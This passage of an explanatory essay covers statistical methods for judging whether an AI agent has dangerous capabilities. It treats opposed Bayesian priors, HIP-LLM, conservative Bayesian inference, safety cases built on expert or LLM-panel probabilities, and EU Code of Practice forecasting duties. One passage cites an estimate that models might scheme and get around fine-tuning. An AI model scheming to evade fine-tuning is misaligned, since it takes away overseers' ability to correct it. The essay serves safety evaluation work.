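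For a dangerous capability, the opposed views belong to a sceptic, who doubts that the agent is dangerous, and a concerned evaluator, who expects that it is. Suppose the sceptic uses the halved prior, Beta(3,7), and the concerned evaluator uses its mirror image, Beta(7,3). Before the test, they give the agent a 9% and a 91% chance of exceeding the 50% threshold. Their views after the test depend on the score:

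| Tasks solved out of 20 | Sceptic's chance that the rate exceeds 50% | Concerned evaluator's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| 10 | 23% | 77% |
| 13 | 64% | 97% |
| 17 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

At a 95% standard, a score of 3 or lower reassures even the concerned evaluator, and a score of 17 or higher convinces even the sceptic. With a flat prior, the corresponding scores are 6 and 14. Using the two opposed priors therefore requires stronger evidence in both directions, and scores from 4 to 16 are inconclusive. If the agent scored 13, the evaluators could add tasks. If it continued to solve 65% of them, the sceptic would be convinced after about 60 tasks in total.

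Somebody still has to choose how strong the two priors are. A developer could weaken the concerned prior until little evidence was needed to overcome it, so the choice belongs in the record filed before the run. It also makes sense to keep safeguards in place while the two priors lead to different conclusions, because the evaluation has not then shown the agent to be safe.

### Using a set of priors

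An expert may not be able to choose a single prior honestly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* introduces HIP-LLM, a framework in which the assessor gives ranges instead. For example, an assessor might expect a model's reliability at reasoning to be between 80% and 90%, and give that expectation the weight of 30 to 100 observations. HIP-LLM calculates posteriors for the priors within these ranges and reports the highest and lowest results. The framework is hierarchical, so the assessor also gives a range for how similar the model's success rates are across related kinds of task.

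The same idea applies to a single success rate. Suppose the expert in the running example expects a rate between 20% and 40% and considers that view worth between 10 and 30 observations. After 13 successes, the posterior mean is between 38% and 57%, and the chance that the rate exceeds one half is between 4% and 77%. Modest vagueness about the prior therefore makes the answer to the safety question very vague. The developer can use the 77% if it wants to be cautious, or run more tasks until the range is narrow enough to support a decision.

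HIP-LLM assumes that the AI model starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. Its designers say that long-running agents break this assumption when one task affects the next. One way to keep the statistical model simple is to treat each complete agent run as a single trial, provided the agent's environment is reset between runs.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Ranges still require the expert to accept a particular family of curves, whereas conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements the expert can defend. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), this method considers all the priors that satisfy those statements and reports the most conservative result.

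Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for this worst case. The events they want to rule out are accidents, but the mathematics is the same if the event is an agent's success at a dangerous task. Suppose the expert's only statement is that the success rate is at most g, with confidence q. The developer wants to show that the rate is at most p, a less demanding limit. After n tasks without a success, the lowest possible confidence is

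q(1−g)^n / [q(1−g)^n + (1−q)(1−p)^n]

The worst prior places all of the expert's confidence, q, at g. A score of zero is less probable at g than at any other rate the expert considers likely, so it supports g least. The prior places the remaining probability just above p because, among dangerous agents, those with rates close to p are the most likely to score zero by luck.

The expert with the Beta(1,19) prior is about 62% sure that the rate is at most 5%. Suppose this is the only part of the prior that the expert can justify, and the developer wants to show that the rate is at most 10%. After zero successes in 20, the worst-case confidence is

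0.62 × 0.95^20 / (0.62 × 0.95^20 + 0.38 × 0.90^20) = 83%

The full Beta(1,19) prior gives 98.4%. Much of that reassurance therefore comes from the shape of the curve, which the expert may never have thought about. The flat prior gives 89%, so the worst case is more cautious than using no expert. To reach 95% with only the expert's one statement, the developer would need 46 tasks without a success, compared with 28 under the flat prior.

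With a stronger belief, the method can require fewer tests than the usual approach. Zhao and colleagues give the example of showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. A classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 69 million if assessors are already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than humans, and 476 million if they are only 10% sure. A developer therefore has a strong incentive to overstate this confidence, and the method has no safeguard against unjustified confidence.

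If the agent solves even one of the 20 tasks, the worst-case confidence falls to zero, because the worst prior can place all the expert's confidence at a success rate of exactly zero, which the solved task rules out. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by also assuming a lowest possible failure rate. In the agent example, a floor of 1% gives a confidence of about 50% after one success.

Their analysis of updated vehicles is relevant to developers who argue that a new model is safe because the previous one was. Suppose the old version of a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If assessors are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The assumption is often doubtful for AI models, because developers usually want the new model to be more capable, and it may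 also be better at dangerous tasks.

Conservative Bayesian inference can be less cautious than its name suggests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that conservatism is relative, because the worst prior depends on the observed results, the stated beliefs and the claim. Zhao and colleagues add that an analyst who uses the worst prior for one claim to assess another will err towards optimism. The method also assumes that tests are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from this assumption had a significant effect. An evaluation with several near-copies of each task would need a different statistical model.

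### Who should supply the prior

A developer that supplies its own prior has a conflict of interest, which none of these methods removes. Barrett and colleagues recommend dividing the work much as a court does. The developer's team would make the strongest honest case for safety, colleagues outside the team would look for flaws in it, and then third parties would do the same. As evidence that outsiders help, they cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile-defence system.

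Barrett and colleagues expect the two sides' biases to cancel out, at least to a substantial degree. But that requires the biases to be about equally strong, and a developer usually has more staff and information than its critics. When eliciting a prior, evaluators can reduce this problem by separating evidence from judgement. The developer supplies the dossier, including earlier models' scores and relevant changes in training, and experts with no stake in the release supply the prior. The developer's staff can also record their own prior, since they may know something the dossier omits.

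Independent experts aren't necessarily accurate, so they need a record of past predictions as much as the developer's experts do. Those who earn a living by warning about AI may lean towards high estimates. Publishing the results under both the developer's and the independent experts' priors would let a regulator see whether the decision depends on which experts it trusts.

### Expert probabilities in safety cases

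A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Evaluation results are only part of it. Barrett and colleagues examined a case that an AI system would not enable serious cyberattacks. Some of its claims are about the future, such as the claim that the developer would take a dangerous model offline within a day. No benchmark can measure that, so someone has to estimate the probability.

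The doubt in these probabilities compounds quickly. If a claim needs three independent supporting claims with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, the probability that all three are true is only 43%. In a fragment with seven components, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that experts can justify such figures, especially for future events, though an argument with several independent lines of support might need less confidence in each component.

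Many practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, recommend its final figures only for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of an argument. This is a reason to be cautious about any rule that approves a model because a calculation based on expert judgement reaches 95%.

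Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method to make expert probabilities more reproducible. In a normal Delphi study, experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In this version, all 50 experts were copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 different roles. They answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate gave more weight to experts whose answers varied less between rounds.

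On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with known answers, this panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters by the researchers' measure. The researchers then used it to estimate how likely each of eight objections to the safety case was to hold. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, including that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, and 19% for the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten repeats, the standard deviations of the estimates were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

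That shows the answers are repeatable, but not that they are right. Copies of one model probably share most of their errors, and seven such similar answers to different questions may reflect a tendency of the model. When calculating uncertainty for the Metaculus questions, the researchers also gave every estimate a weight of 10 pseudo-counts, however much was known about the question. They suggest combining language models with human experts, which would at least add some independent knowledge.

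### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to forecasting dates rather than evaluation scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the code as a voluntary framework that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

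Each signatory to the code defines tiers of risk and the safeguards it would need at each tier. For every risk with such tiers, its safety framework must contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" in a higher tier than any of its current models has reached. The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must justify them and state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) provides a safety framework template, based mainly on the code, with a section for these estimates.

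This duty doesn't require anyone to predict a particular model's score before a test, but a regulator could use the forecasts to check a developer's priors. Suppose a tier begins at a 50% success rate, and the developer has forecast a 30% chance that its next model will cross that threshold. If its expert then gives a Beta(6,14) prior for the model, that prior implies only a 3% chance. The developer would have to explain what it had learned since the forecast, or use a less reassuring prior.

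Somebody at the regulator would need time to make such comparisons. When the code came out, the experts who had led the chapter's drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking frontier AI development. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records. The unit could also keep developers' forecasts and score them once the models arrive.
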